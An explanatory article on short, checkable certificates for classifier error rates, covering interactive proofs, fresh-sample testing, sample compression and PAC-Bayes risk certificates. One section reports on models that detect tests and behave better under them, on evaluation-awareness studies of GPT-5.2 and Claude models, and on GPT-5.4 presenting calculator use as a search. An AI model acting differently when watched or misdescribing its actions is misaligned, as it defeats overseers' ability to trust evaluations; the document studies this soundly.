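# Short, checkable certificates for the error rates of learned classifiers

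## What exactly would a certificate of a classifier's error rate prove?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a small set. For example, a mail filter marks each message "block" or "allow". Developers now obtain most classifiers by machine learning, so nobody has written down the rule the program follows, and a customer usually has only the developer's word for its error rate. A certificate of the error rate is a string that the developer publishes with the classifier to help a distrustful party check the claimed rate without repeating the developer's work. Two fields bear on whether such certificates can exist. Learning theory studies how much data it takes to find a classifier with few errors. The theory of interactive proofs has studied since the mid-1980s how a party with little computing power can check the claims of one with much more. *Interactive Proofs for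 Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) combined the two.

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at MIT, Shafer (2026) presents the problem as a sale. A seller has supposedly collected a lot of good data and trained a good model on it. The seller quotes 80% accuracy on a validation set (examples kept out of training) and asks $1,000,000. To decide whether to accept, the buyer could gather data, train a rival model and compare the two, but a buyer who can do that has little reason to buy. Shafer therefore repeats on several slides that "Verification must be cheaper than learning".

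Suppose a seller claims that a message filter errs on at most 3% of messages. The buyer would accept that rate but wants to reject the filter if it errs on 5% or more. The difference between the two rates, 0.02, is the tolerance gap, g. Some gap is unavoidable, because distinguishing 3% from 3.01% would take an impractical amount of evidence. The seller also needs a gap, because a model's owner often knows only roughly whether the claim holds, as Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) point out in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. A filter with a 4% error rate falls inside the gap, so the buyer can validly accept or reject it.

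### Error rates and classes of classifiers

An error rate belongs to a classifier and a source of inputs together. The source is the input distribution D, which fixes how likely each input is to turn up and with which correct label; for the filter, it might be next month's messages at the buyer's company. One draw from D, a message x with its correct label y, is a labelled sample. The error rate, or loss, of a classifier h is the probability that it gets such a draw wrong:

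L_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]

The same filter can have quite different error rates at a bank and at a hospital. The error rate is also an average, so it can hide frequent errors within a small group. Suppose the filter errs on every message in some language that makes up 2% of the traffic, and on 1% of everything else. Its error rate is 2.98%, so the seller's claim is still true. The buyer could ask for a separate figure for that language, but Couteau and colleagues show that claims about rare groups take more work to check, unless someone can sample directly from the group. The label y also has to be correct. If the buyer's reviewers mislabel 1% of messages, the measured rate can differ from the true one by up to one percentage point, which is half the tolerance gap.

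Learning theory also considers the hypothesis class, which is the set of classifiers the learner chooses from. A very simple class contains filters that compute a suspicion score for each message and block everything above some cut-off, with one filter for each possible cut-off. Learning from a richer class takes more data, and the usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling that set, some classifier in the class produces exactly those labels; d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The cut-off filters have d = 1, because moving the cut-off can give any single message either label, but no cut-off blocks the lower-scoring of two messages and lets the other through. Filters with d separate cut-offs, one for each of d kinds of message, form a class of VC dimension d.

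In the agnostic setting, no classifier in the class has to be perfect, and a learner succeeds if it finds a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the lowest in the class. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² labelled samples, where d is the VC dimension of the class. With ε = 0.02, that is about 2,500 samples per unit of d, before constant factors, so a rich class can require millions of samples that the buyer hopes not to collect.

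### Prover and verifier

In the language of proof systems, the seller is the prover, who makes the claim and does not have to be trusted. The buyer, or an auditor or program acting for the buyer, is the verifier and has fewer resources. A proof system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that if the filter errs on at most 3% of messages and the seller follows the procedure, the buyer accepts with high probability. Soundness means that if the filter errs on 5% or more, the buyer rejects with high probability, whatever the seller sends. "High" can start as low as two thirds. Kolli and Anand (2026), in *Verification in ML*, their notes of a lecture by Shafi Goldwasser, explain that repeating a procedure independently and taking the majority outcome shrinks the chance of a mistake exponentially. For the filter, though, each independent repetition needs fresh messages.

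The simplest kind of proof is a single message, after which the verifier decides alone. Kolli and Anand give the example of a prover who claims that a number N is the product of two large primes. The prover sends the primes, and the verifier multiplies them. If the claim is false, no message will pass the check. The filter's seller could similarly post one string beside the download, without hearing from buyers. But unlike the prover and verifier, who both have N, the buyer can only sample from D, so an unlucky sample can mislead the buyer however good the string is.

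In an interactive proof, the two parties exchange several messages and the verifier makes random choices. The seller might send a verdict on each of several thousand messages, and the buyer would pick some at random and check them. The number of samples the verifier needs can depend heavily on the format. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) cites a result on estimating the entropy of a distribution over N possible values. Without a prover, this takes nearly N samples, but roughly √N are enough to verify a prover's figure in a two-message exchange where the verifier keeps its random choices secret.

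An argument is a proof system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. A seller who could break the underlying cryptography could pass off a filter with a 20% error rate as more accurate than it is, so the buyer has to assume that no seller can. Arguments often rest on commitments, short cryptographic values that fix a model or dataset without revealing it. It is less clear whether arguments can also reduce the number of samples the verifier needs. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) suggests future work on a scheme that would use commitments and short arguments to replace most of the verifier's sampling with communication.

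### Four claims behind one sentence

"This filter is wrong at most 3% of the time" can stand for several statements, and they call for different evidence.

| Claim about the filter | Data the verifier needs | Access to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| It errs on at most 3% of the buyer's messages | Fresh messages from the buyer's traffic, with correct labels for those the buyer checks | Outputs |
| Its error rate is within 1 point of the lowest in a named class | Fresh labelled messages, in numbers that grow with the VC dimension | Outputs, and a definition of the class |
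| It scored 97% on a named dataset | That dataset and its labels, nothing fresh | A commitment to the weights |
| It errs on at most 3% of inputs from a distribution that someone has written down in full | None, if a written rule also gives every correct label | Weights |

Most buyers want a bound on the error rate over their own messages, and Couteau and colleagues set out to certify such a bound. But a useless filter can meet it. If only 2% of messages deserve blocking, a filter that lets everything through has an error rate of 2%, which is lower than the seller promised.

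Comparing the filter with the best in its class would expose that trick, provided the class contains a filter that errs on, say, 0.1% of messages. The comparison also helps the seller when the task is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that a classifier with a 15% loss could be amazingly good or very poor compared with the rest of its class. The buyer can estimate the 15% from a modest sample, but cannot easily estimate the lowest loss in the class, because that depends on every classifier in it, including those nobody has tried. Proof systems for this relative claim are called PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) proves that the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labelled samples, even with help from a prover that knows the distribution perfectly.

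An absolute claim also implies a relative one. No classifier can have an error rate below zero, so a filter with an error rate of 3% is within 3 percentage points of the best in any class. A relative claim adds something only when its slack is smaller than the error rate. The realizable case, where some classifier in the class is perfect, is easy for the same reason. The buyer only has to test the filter and check that its error is small.

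Shafer's seller claims "80% accuracy on validation set", which, read literally, describes a fixed list of examples and is neither of these claims. Cryptography can make such a statement checkable. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, produce proofs that a model with fixed, private weights reaches a stated score on public inputs. The buyer then knows that the seller calculated the score correctly. But a filter that memorised 1,000 test messages during training scores 100% on them, and the proof of that score would be valid. Couteau and colleagues note that an owner can also steer a correctly computed evaluation through the choice of data, metric or training settings. Proving that the seller trained the model as promised does not establish its error rate either. Goldwasser and colleagues give the case of a neural network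 that gets stuck in a poor solution although every step of its training ran correctly; a verifier who cares about the error rate should reject it.

An error rate can be bounded by proof, without sampling, if someone has specified the whole input distribution and the correct answer to every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for small models that return the largest of K numbers, using knowledge of the models' internal workings to derive lower bounds on their accuracy. The models were one-layer transformers without most of the usual parts, and the paper calls the task a toy one. The same approach would not work for a message filter, because nobody can specify the distribution of next month's messages or exactly which ones should be blocked.

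The nearest substitute is a public program that generates artificial messages. A certificate obtained that way covers only the generated messages, unless someone can bound how far they differ from real ones. Couteau and colleagues show that if the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most τ, the error rates also differ by at most τ. With τ = 0.02, a filter certified at 3% on generated messages might err on 5% of real ones, using up the whole tolerance gap. Their protocols do not supply a value for τ, and finding one may take many real samples.

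### What a certificate costs

Kolli and Anand list several things that checking "cheaply" can mean, among them fewer samples, worse data, less time and less memory. For comparing certificates, five quantities matter most:

- the length of the certificate, or of all the messages together if the proof is interactive
- the verifier's samples, meaning how many inputs the buyer has to draw from D
- the verifier's evaluations, meaning how many times the buyer has to find out whether the filter is right
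- the verifier's computing time
- the honest prover's work, in samples, evaluations and computing time

Much of the older theory counts a sample and its label as one unit. Couteau and colleagues count them separately, which suits the filter well because the buyer's mail server can log thousands of messages overnight, while a trained reviewer has to read each one to label it. In their basic protocol, the buyer draws on the order of 1/g² messages but evaluates only on the order of 1/g of them. For g = 0.02, that is 2,500 messages drawn and 50 evaluated, ignoring constant factors. The honest prover's work belongs on the list because a scheme is useless if a truthful seller lacks the resources to take part. Soundness has to hold even against cheating provers with far greater resources.

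A short certificate can still take a lot of work to check. The shortest possible certificate is the empty string, where the seller states an error rate of 3%, adds nothing, and leaves the buyer to do all the testing. A recipe such as "run this training program on this public dataset with random seed 7, and you will get my weights" is almost as short. The buyer can check it by repeating the whole training run, but this would only show where the weights came from, not how often the classifier errs.

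*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) gives a less artificial example. It covers learning algorithms that query the data for k averages, with each query depending on the earlier answers. The certificate is the list of queries and answers. The number of samples the learner needs grows roughly with √k, while the number the verifier needs grows only with log k. For a million queries, those factors are 1,000 and about 14. But the computing time stays about the same, because the verifier must also rerun the algorithm on the published answers to check that it would have made those queries. Ngo and Kim say they did not try to reduce the computing time.

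A certificate can also be longer but quicker to check. Suppose the seller fixes the filter, a public lottery draw then selects 2,500 generated messages, and the seller publishes the filter's verdicts on them. This record is much longer than a recipe containing a seed, but the buyer only has to add up the verdicts, which takes almost no computation, and re-evaluate about 50 of them. That is enough as long as the seller could not guess beforehand which 50 the buyer would pick.

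## How much does a test on fresh data establish?

The buyer can check the filter without the seller's help by collecting fresh messages, having reviewers label them, running the filter and counting its mistakes. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes such a test as a game in which a "Learner" tries to convince a "Verifier". The learner hands over a classifier, the verifier then draws examples, and the number of errors gives an upper bound on the true error rate. The seller supplies nothing beyond the classifier, so the certificate is the empty string. A longer certificate is useful only if it saves the buyer something compared with this test.

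### Two sample sizes

Suppose the filter's true error rate is p, and it errs on a share p̂ of m independently drawn messages. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

To derive the bound, let S be the number of errors and pick any λ > 0. S exceeds its mean, mp, by at least mt exactly when exp(λ(S − mp)) is at least exp(λmt). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive random quantity is at least a is at most its mean divided by a. Because the messages are independent, the mean of exp(λ(S − mp)) is a product of m factors, one per message. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), a standard bound for a quantity that can only be 0 or 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(mλ²/8 − λmt), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2mt²). The same argument gives the same bound for counts that are too low, and adding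 the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives m = ln(2/δ)/(2t²). For a margin of one percentage point (t = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the buyer needs 18,445 messages. Halving the margin to half a point raises the number to 73,778. The number grows more slowly with confidence, so 72,544 messages are enough to keep the one-point margin and cut the chance of a misleading sample from one in 20 to one in a million.

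The margin is squared because chance variation in the measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size m. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) gives the standard deviation of the measured rate as √(p(1−p)/m). To distinguish two rates that differ by g, the tester needs this standard deviation to be well below g, so m must grow in proportion to p(1−p)/g².

Hoeffding's bound holds for every error rate p, so it has to allow for p = 0.5, where the number of errors varies most. The number varies much less for a filter that errs on a few percent of messages. With exact binomial probabilities, the buyer can separate 3% from 5% using 1,200 messages, accepting the filter if it errs on 46 or fewer. A 3% filter averages 36 errors and a 5% filter averages 60, and in both cases the chance of a wrong decision is below 5%. Hoeffding's bound, with a cut-off at 4%, would require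 almost 15,000 messages. Langford recommends the exact calculation and criticises the common practice of reporting the measured rate plus or minus two estimated standard deviations. When a classifier makes no errors on the test, that method gives an interval of zero width, even though a finite sample cannot prove that the true error rate is zero.

A clean run has a simpler analysis. If the true error rate is ε or more, the filter gets m independent messages right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to δ gives

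m = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 298.1, so 299 messages without an error support an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at most one in a million at the same confidence takes 2,995,731 messages without an error. For small ε the required number is close to 3/ε, because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε and ln 20 is close to 3.

The number of test examples needed grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because the noise shrinks along with the error rate. The number scales with the variance of each result divided by the square of the gap between the two rates being compared. Here the tester is comparing a rate of zero with a rate of ε, so the gap is ε. The variance is p(1−p), where p is the error rate, and is at most about ε, so the ratio is about ε/ε², or 1/ε. A classifier with error rate ε would make about three errors on 3/ε examples, so seeing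 none is evidence that the true rate is lower.

This zero-failure test can often reject filters from honest sellers. Classifying 59 messages without a mistake is enough to support "at most 5%", but a filter that errs on 3% of messages will classify all 59 correctly only 17% of the time. To pass the 299-message test 95% of the time, a classifier needs a true error rate of about 1 in 5,800. So the test is sound, but it is complete only for products far better than the limit. The 95% describes the procedure, not any particular filter. If 100 sellers submit filters that each err on 1% of messages, about five will pass the 299-message test.

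### The size of the model does not enter

Neither formula contains the number of weights, the training method or the VC dimension. Once the seller has fixed the filter, it misclassifies each fresh message independently with probability p, whether it has ten weights or a hundred billion, so the buyer doesn't need to see the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this to show that learning can take far more samples than checking when the best classifier in the class errs on at most ε/2 of inputs. A verifier needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to check that a proposed classifier has an error rate of at most about ε. Finding such a classifier takes at least on the order of d/ε samples, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Since d can be arbitrarily large, so can the ratio of learning samples to checking samples.

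A buyer who can sample and label fresh data therefore needs no proof that the error rate is at most 3%. A proof could not save much sampling either. Couteau and colleagues show that for error rates not close to 0 or 1, a verifier needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples, however much it interacts with a prover. A certificate could still reduce the labelling, or convince people who did not run the test.

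### What the verdict rests on

Langford calls the independence of the examples the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. Messages can violate this assumption badly. Suppose the 1,200 test messages come from 60 mass mailings of 20 near-identical messages each, and the filter is either right or wrong on a whole mailing. The buyer then has only 60 independent observations. A filter with a 5% error rate has about a 42% chance of getting two or fewer mailings wrong and so passing the test, although the buyer thought that chance was below 5%.

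Safety engineers have the same problem with software. The assessment of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). By the formula above, 99% confidence in that target takes 46,050 failure-free tests if the tests are independent. If they may be correlated, more failure-free tests might not help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that an assessor then needs other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for the absence of failures.

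The examples also have to come from the same distribution as the messages the buyer will filter. Last month's messages represent next month's only if the traffic stays much the same, and no calculation on last month's sample can confirm that it will.

Correct labels matter more as the claimed error rate falls. Reviewers who mislabel one message in 10,000 hardly affect a test that distinguishes a 3% error rate from a 5% one. But a test to support a claim of one error in a million might require zero failures on three million messages. The same reviewers would mislabel about 300 of those messages, so even a perfect filter would fail.

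Finally, the seller has to finalise the filter before the tester draws the sample. Otherwise the filter could memorise the test messages. Couteau and colleagues note that a model cannot be overfitted to the samples if the owner finalises it first and the samples are independent. If the seller later updates the filter, this protection no longer applies, so the new version needs a new test.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) deliberately break this rule in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, a proposal for certifying age-estimation software at shop tills. They ran two algorithms on sets of 60, 200, 600 and 1,550 images of people aged 12 to 17, and each time set the cut-off just above the highest age the algorithm estimated for any of them. The software therefore passes automatically, and its score is the share of adults it lets through without a manual check. They warn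 that choosing the cut-off after the test may make the software look more reliable than it is. For a single cut-off and independent samples, however, the same bound still holds. The chosen cut-off misses more than a share ε of minors only if all m test faces fell below the cut-off that misses exactly ε, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)^m. This bound is not guaranteed if the seller can adjust more than one number.

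### One test set, several classifiers

Developers often train several candidates and use one test set to pick the best. The winner's score is then biased, because luck helps determine which candidate makes the fewest errors. Suppose 20 candidates all have an error rate of 1% and err independently. Each has a 5% chance of passing the 299-message test, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

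If the developer fixes all k candidates before anyone draws the sample, the union bound corrects the calculation. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each candidate's measured rate differs from its true rate by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2mt²), then the probability that any of the k rates does so is at most 2k exp(−2mt²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives m = ln(2k/δ)/(2t²). The zero-failure rule likewise uses δ/k in place of δ.

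| Candidates fixed in advance | Samples to fix every error rate to within 1 point | Clean run needed to support "at most 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 | 299 |
| 20 | 33,424 | 597 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,522 | 1,673 |

*All at 95% confidence, for all candidates together.*

Testing a million candidates requires less than six times as many samples as testing one, because the sample size depends on the number of candidates, k, only through a logarithm. The guarantee covers all the candidates at once, so the developer may choose among them by any rule, including lowest measured error. It does not cover a model that the developer adjusts after seeing its score and then retests on the same data, because the adjusted model depends on the sample.

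### Can a model recognise the test?

A test on messages drawn from the buyer's real traffic estimates the error rate in use, even if the model can detect some tests. Suppose a filter has a built-in test detector, and errs on 1% of the messages the detector marks as tests and on 20% of the rest. If the detector marks 5% of the buyer's traffic, the error rate in use is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20%, or about 19%. A tester who draws messages from that traffic will also measure about 19%, because the detector will mark about 5% of the sample too. The same holds for any classifier that is a fixed function of its input alone, because its output for a message doesn't depend on whether the message is part of a test.

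The objection becomes serious if the tester writes special messages and the detector marks all of them. The measured rate would then be 1%.

The problem also becomes serious if the filter keeps state. A filter that counts its messages could behave well for the first 10,000 and then fail, so it would pass a 1,200-message test on genuine traffic. A filter that reads the clock or takes instructions from the seller's server could do something similar. To rule this out, the buyer has to run the filter without memory or outside connections, both in the test and in use, or treat the counter and the clock as part of the input and sample them too.

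In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how easily a language model can tell tests from real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.2 generate a new one. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then judged whether complete transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.38% of about 300,000 real conversations as evaluations, and 5.12% of about 224,000 replayed ones. They labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations, which included coding benchmarks and tests for scheming, as evaluations. The cues cited in the model's reasoning were mostly obvious ones, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

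These figures fit the argument about fixed functions, since GPT-5.2 flagged replayed real inputs about as often as real ones. But they measure whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it acts on that recognition. A tester also can't rely on the model to mention its suspicions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. The share of evaluations the model identified rose from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the share in which it raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

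Even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, a test can mislead if its conditions differ from those in use. Williams and colleagues used their replayed conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

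### Why the result does not transfer

Suppose the buyer's test goes well, and the buyer publishes all 1,200 messages with their labels and the filter's verdicts. A second company can run the filter on the same messages to confirm every verdict, and have its own reviewers check the labels. But it cannot tell from the file how the buyer chose the messages. Someone who wants to promote a filter with a 20% error rate can run it on about 1,500 messages, delete the roughly 300 it gets wrong, and publish a perfect record on the remaining 1,200 that would pass both checks.

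The first buyer can rely on the test because they drew the sample. Everyone else has to trust whoever made the record. By contrast, anyone can check a number's prime factors by multiplying them, without trusting the person who found them.

A third party therefore has to trust the tester or repeat the test. Much certification relies on trust. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues want to offer their age-estimation tests as a service to vendors who need a regulator's approval. The regulator would have to trust whoever picks the faces. Couteau and colleagues consider having one trusted auditor collect a shared set of real audit data for everybody, but they regard this as a much stronger and less reasonable assumption than relying on a public lottery to select generated data. Even an honest tester's result covers only the traffic the tester sampled.

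Repeating the test for every interested party takes a lot of work. If 100 buyers each label 1,200 messages, they label 120,000 between them to answer much the same question. Some outsiders cannot repeat it at all, because they lack the data. Williams and colleagues' predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 1.75 when they used OpenAI's private traffic, and 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024.

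## Can the training data supply the certificate?

A fresh test uses up labelled messages that the seller could have trained on. The seller already has a labelled training set, and scoring the filter on it takes almost no work. By itself that score is poor evidence, because the filter may have memorised the messages. But the training score bounds the error rate if the filter is simple enough to rebuild from very little information.

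### Rebuilding the filter from a few examples

Sample compression measures simplicity by counting training examples. *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (2024) traces the idea to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1986. Suppose a seller trains on m messages, and a program fixed in advance can rebuild the filter from only k of them. If the rebuilt filter is right on all the others, then at confidence 1 − δ its error rate is at most

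(ln C(m,k) + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k)

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of m.

Suppose a filter has 20 cut-offs, one for each kind of message, and some choice of cut-offs labels every message correctly. For each kind, the seller keeps the lowest-scoring message labelled "block", and the program sets the cut-off just below that message's score. The rebuilt filter then labels all the other training messages correctly.

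The proof starts with the case where the seller picks k positions in the dataset before seeing any messages, say the first 20. The filter rebuilt from those k messages does not depend on the other m − k, so those serve as a fresh test. If the filter's error rate is above ε, it passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k), which is at most exp(−ε(m − k)). The seller actually picks the positions after seeing all the data, but there are only C(m,k) choices. By the union bound, the probability that any of them yields a filter with an error rate above ε that passes its own test is at most C(m,k) · exp(−ε(m − k)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. According to *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), Laviolette and colleagues derived their 2005 version of the bound from Langford's bound for test sets.

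For m = 10,000, k = 20 and δ = 0.05, ln C(m,k) is 141.85 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 9,980 gives an error bound of 1.45%. Almost all of this comes from the first term, which is there because the seller can choose the 20 examples after seeing the data. By the zero-failure rule, 10,000 fresh messages without an error would support a bound of 0.03%, almost 50 times lower, and about 207 would be enough to support 1.45%.

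A filter that makes mistakes on its training data gets a weaker certificate. The same argument works with a binomial tail in place of the clean run, but if the 20-example filter errs on 3% of the remaining messages, the upper bound on its error rate is just under 7%. That is above the buyer's 5% rejection threshold. A fresh test of 10,000 messages with the same 3% error rate would give a bound of about 3.3%.

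### PAC-Bayes bounds

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) lists support vector machines and decision trees among the methods that fit sample compression. Ordinary neural networks fit it less easily because their weights depend a little on every training example. PAC-Bayes bounds measure simplicity differently, by how far training moved the classifier from the developer's starting guess.

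The guess is the prior, P, a probability distribution over classifiers that the developer fixes without using the data behind the certificate. After training, the developer picks a second distribution, the posterior Q, in any way at all. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over classifiers h drawn from Q

It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q concentrates on classifiers that P considered unlikely. Write L_S(Q) for the average error of Q's classifiers on the m training examples and L_D(Q) for their average true error rate. In a version due to McAllester and Maurer, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

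L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)]

For a single classifier h fixed in advance, let u(h) be 2m times the squared difference between its training error and its true error rate. Maurer showed that, for all but tiny samples, the mean of exp(u(h)) over random samples is at most 2√m. The same limit holds after averaging over the prior P, because P does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average of exp(u(h)) under P is therefore at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. By a standard inequality, for any Q, the average of u(h) under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(u(h)) under P. Rearranging gives the bound.

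That last step controls an average over Q, so the guarantee is for a randomised classifier that draws new weights from Q for each message. Such a filter might block one message and let an identical one through. The buyer could use the majority vote of Q's classifiers instead, but the certified error rate then doubles. The majority is wrong only on messages that at least half of the classifiers get wrong, so it errs at most twice as often as the randomised filter.

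With continuous weights, Q cannot shrink to a single classifier, because the divergence would be infinite. It can if the developer rounds the weights so that each classifier has a finite code. The prior can then give a classifier with a code of b bits a weight of about 2^(−b), and if Q contains only that classifier, the divergence is about b · ln 2. The code must be short, however. If a filter errs on 3% of 10,000 training messages, certifying an error rate of at most 5% requires a code of at most about 70 bits. With a million messages, the limit is about 7,000 bits.

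### Risk certificates for neural networks

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained randomised networks to keep bounds of this kind low, and called the resulting bounds risk certificates. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their best certificate was 1.55%, for a network that misclassified 1.04% of the test images. An earlier method by Dziugaite and Roy had certified an error rate of at most 21% for a network with a 12% test error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the tightest certificate in the 2020 paper was 16.67%, against a test error of 14.75%.

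These figures depend heavily on the prior. For the 1.55% certificate, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior on part of the data and calculated the certificate on the rest. The prior network already had a test error of 1.04%, and the second stage of training did not improve on that. With a prior centred on random weights, the same kind of network got a certificate of 21.65% and a test error of 5.13%. The best CIFAR-10 result used 35,000 images for the prior and 15,000 for the certificate, and the second stage only lowered the test error from 14.90% to 14.75%. This looks a lot like holding out 15,000 images and testing on them, and *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) argues that on tasks like CIFAR-10 the approach becomes equivalent to an ordinary split into training and test data.

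### Bounds for larger models

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) is the closest work to the message filter, and bounds the error rate of language models that judge whether a chatbot exchange is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner start from a published judge, such as Llama Guard 3, and adapt it by training very few numbers. Only the adaptation counts towards the length of the code, because the base model is fixed beforehand. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adaptation consists of 32 two-bit numbers and a 16-bit scale factor, or 80 bits.

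On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled exchanges, the certificates for five models ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%, each within two percentage points of the model's test error. LoRA, a standard way of adapting language models, gave lower test errors of about 14%, but its codes were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long and its certificates were all 100%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Small datasets also weaken the certificates. With 792 examples, one model had a test error of 20.4% and a certificate of 39.4%.

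Lamb and colleagues also compared their certificates with tests on held-out data. On the 792-example set, the training-data certificate was up to 27 points lower than the bound from the held-out test when the developer held out very little. Once the developer held out about 10% of the examples, the held-out test gave the tighter bound. On a set of about 29,000 examples, holding out 1% was enough. So certificates from training data are most useful to a developer who has few labelled examples and cannot spare any for testing.

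Bazinet and colleagues wanted a bound for a network exactly as its developer trained it, with no rounding or randomising. They trained a second, simpler network that has a good bound of its own, and measured how often the two disagree on unlabelled images. The original network can be wrong only where the simple one is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the simple network's error rate plus the disagreement rate. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84%, the tightest bound was 17.36%. It came from training the simple network on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest, so it also relies on a fresh test. When the simple network was instead rebuilt from chosen examples by sample compression, the bound was 57.13%.

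For large language models, most bounds concern log loss instead of an error rate. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and its log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case in which the training loss is about 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and the bound adds about 1.8, for a total of about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14%, and 3.8 nats to about 2%. The bound applies to a compressed and smoothed version of the model, and covers only its predictions of newly drawn next tokens in contexts from the training text.

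Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that these bounds apply to versions compressed to 2 bits per weight and may not hold for the original models. A non-vacuous bound can also be only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.84 bits, while random guessing scores 15.62 and the model's measured loss is 7.37.

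*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. In this scheme, a student model generates candidate training texts, a teacher model trained on real data picks among them, and the code records only the picks. Anyone with the code could repeat the training and get the same student. But Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing the code, because encoding can take time exponential in the divergence between teacher and student. Decoding would take about as much compute as ordinary training. The calculated length is enough for studying why large models generalise, but a distrustful buyer would have no code to check it against.

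### What an outsider can check

Sample compression comes much closer to a usable certificate. The seller of the 20-cut-off filter can publish the training set, the rebuilding program and the positions of the 20 chosen messages (about 205 bits). The buyer runs the program, confirms that the result matches the filter on sale, tests it on the other 9,980 messages and redoes the division. These checks take little computation, but they don't show where the messages came from or when the seller wrote the program.

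A dishonest seller can exploit the first gap by deleting the messages the filter gets wrong, just as with a published test record. The formula still gives 1.45%, whatever the true error rate. An honest seller can cause the same problem by accident, for example by removing messages that reviewers found ambiguous, since the filter probably does worst on those.

The second gap, which is worse, is that the seller can write the rebuilding program after seeing the data and put all 10,000 messages and their labels inside it. The program then needs no examples, so k = 0 and the formula gives 0.03%, although the filter has no basis for classifying any other message. In the PAC-Bayes version, the seller trains the network first and then presents it as the prior. The divergence is then zero, and for a network that memorised 10,000 messages the bound is about 2%, below the 3% the seller promised.

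This can also happen without intent to deceive. Lamb and colleagues state that their certificates require a base model independent of the certification sample. Their code is short because it omits the base model, so its length would not count anything the base model had already learned from those examples. BeaverTails came out in 2023, before Llama Guard 3, so a buyer would want evidence that its examples were not in the base model's training data, which an adaptation length of 80 bits does not provide.

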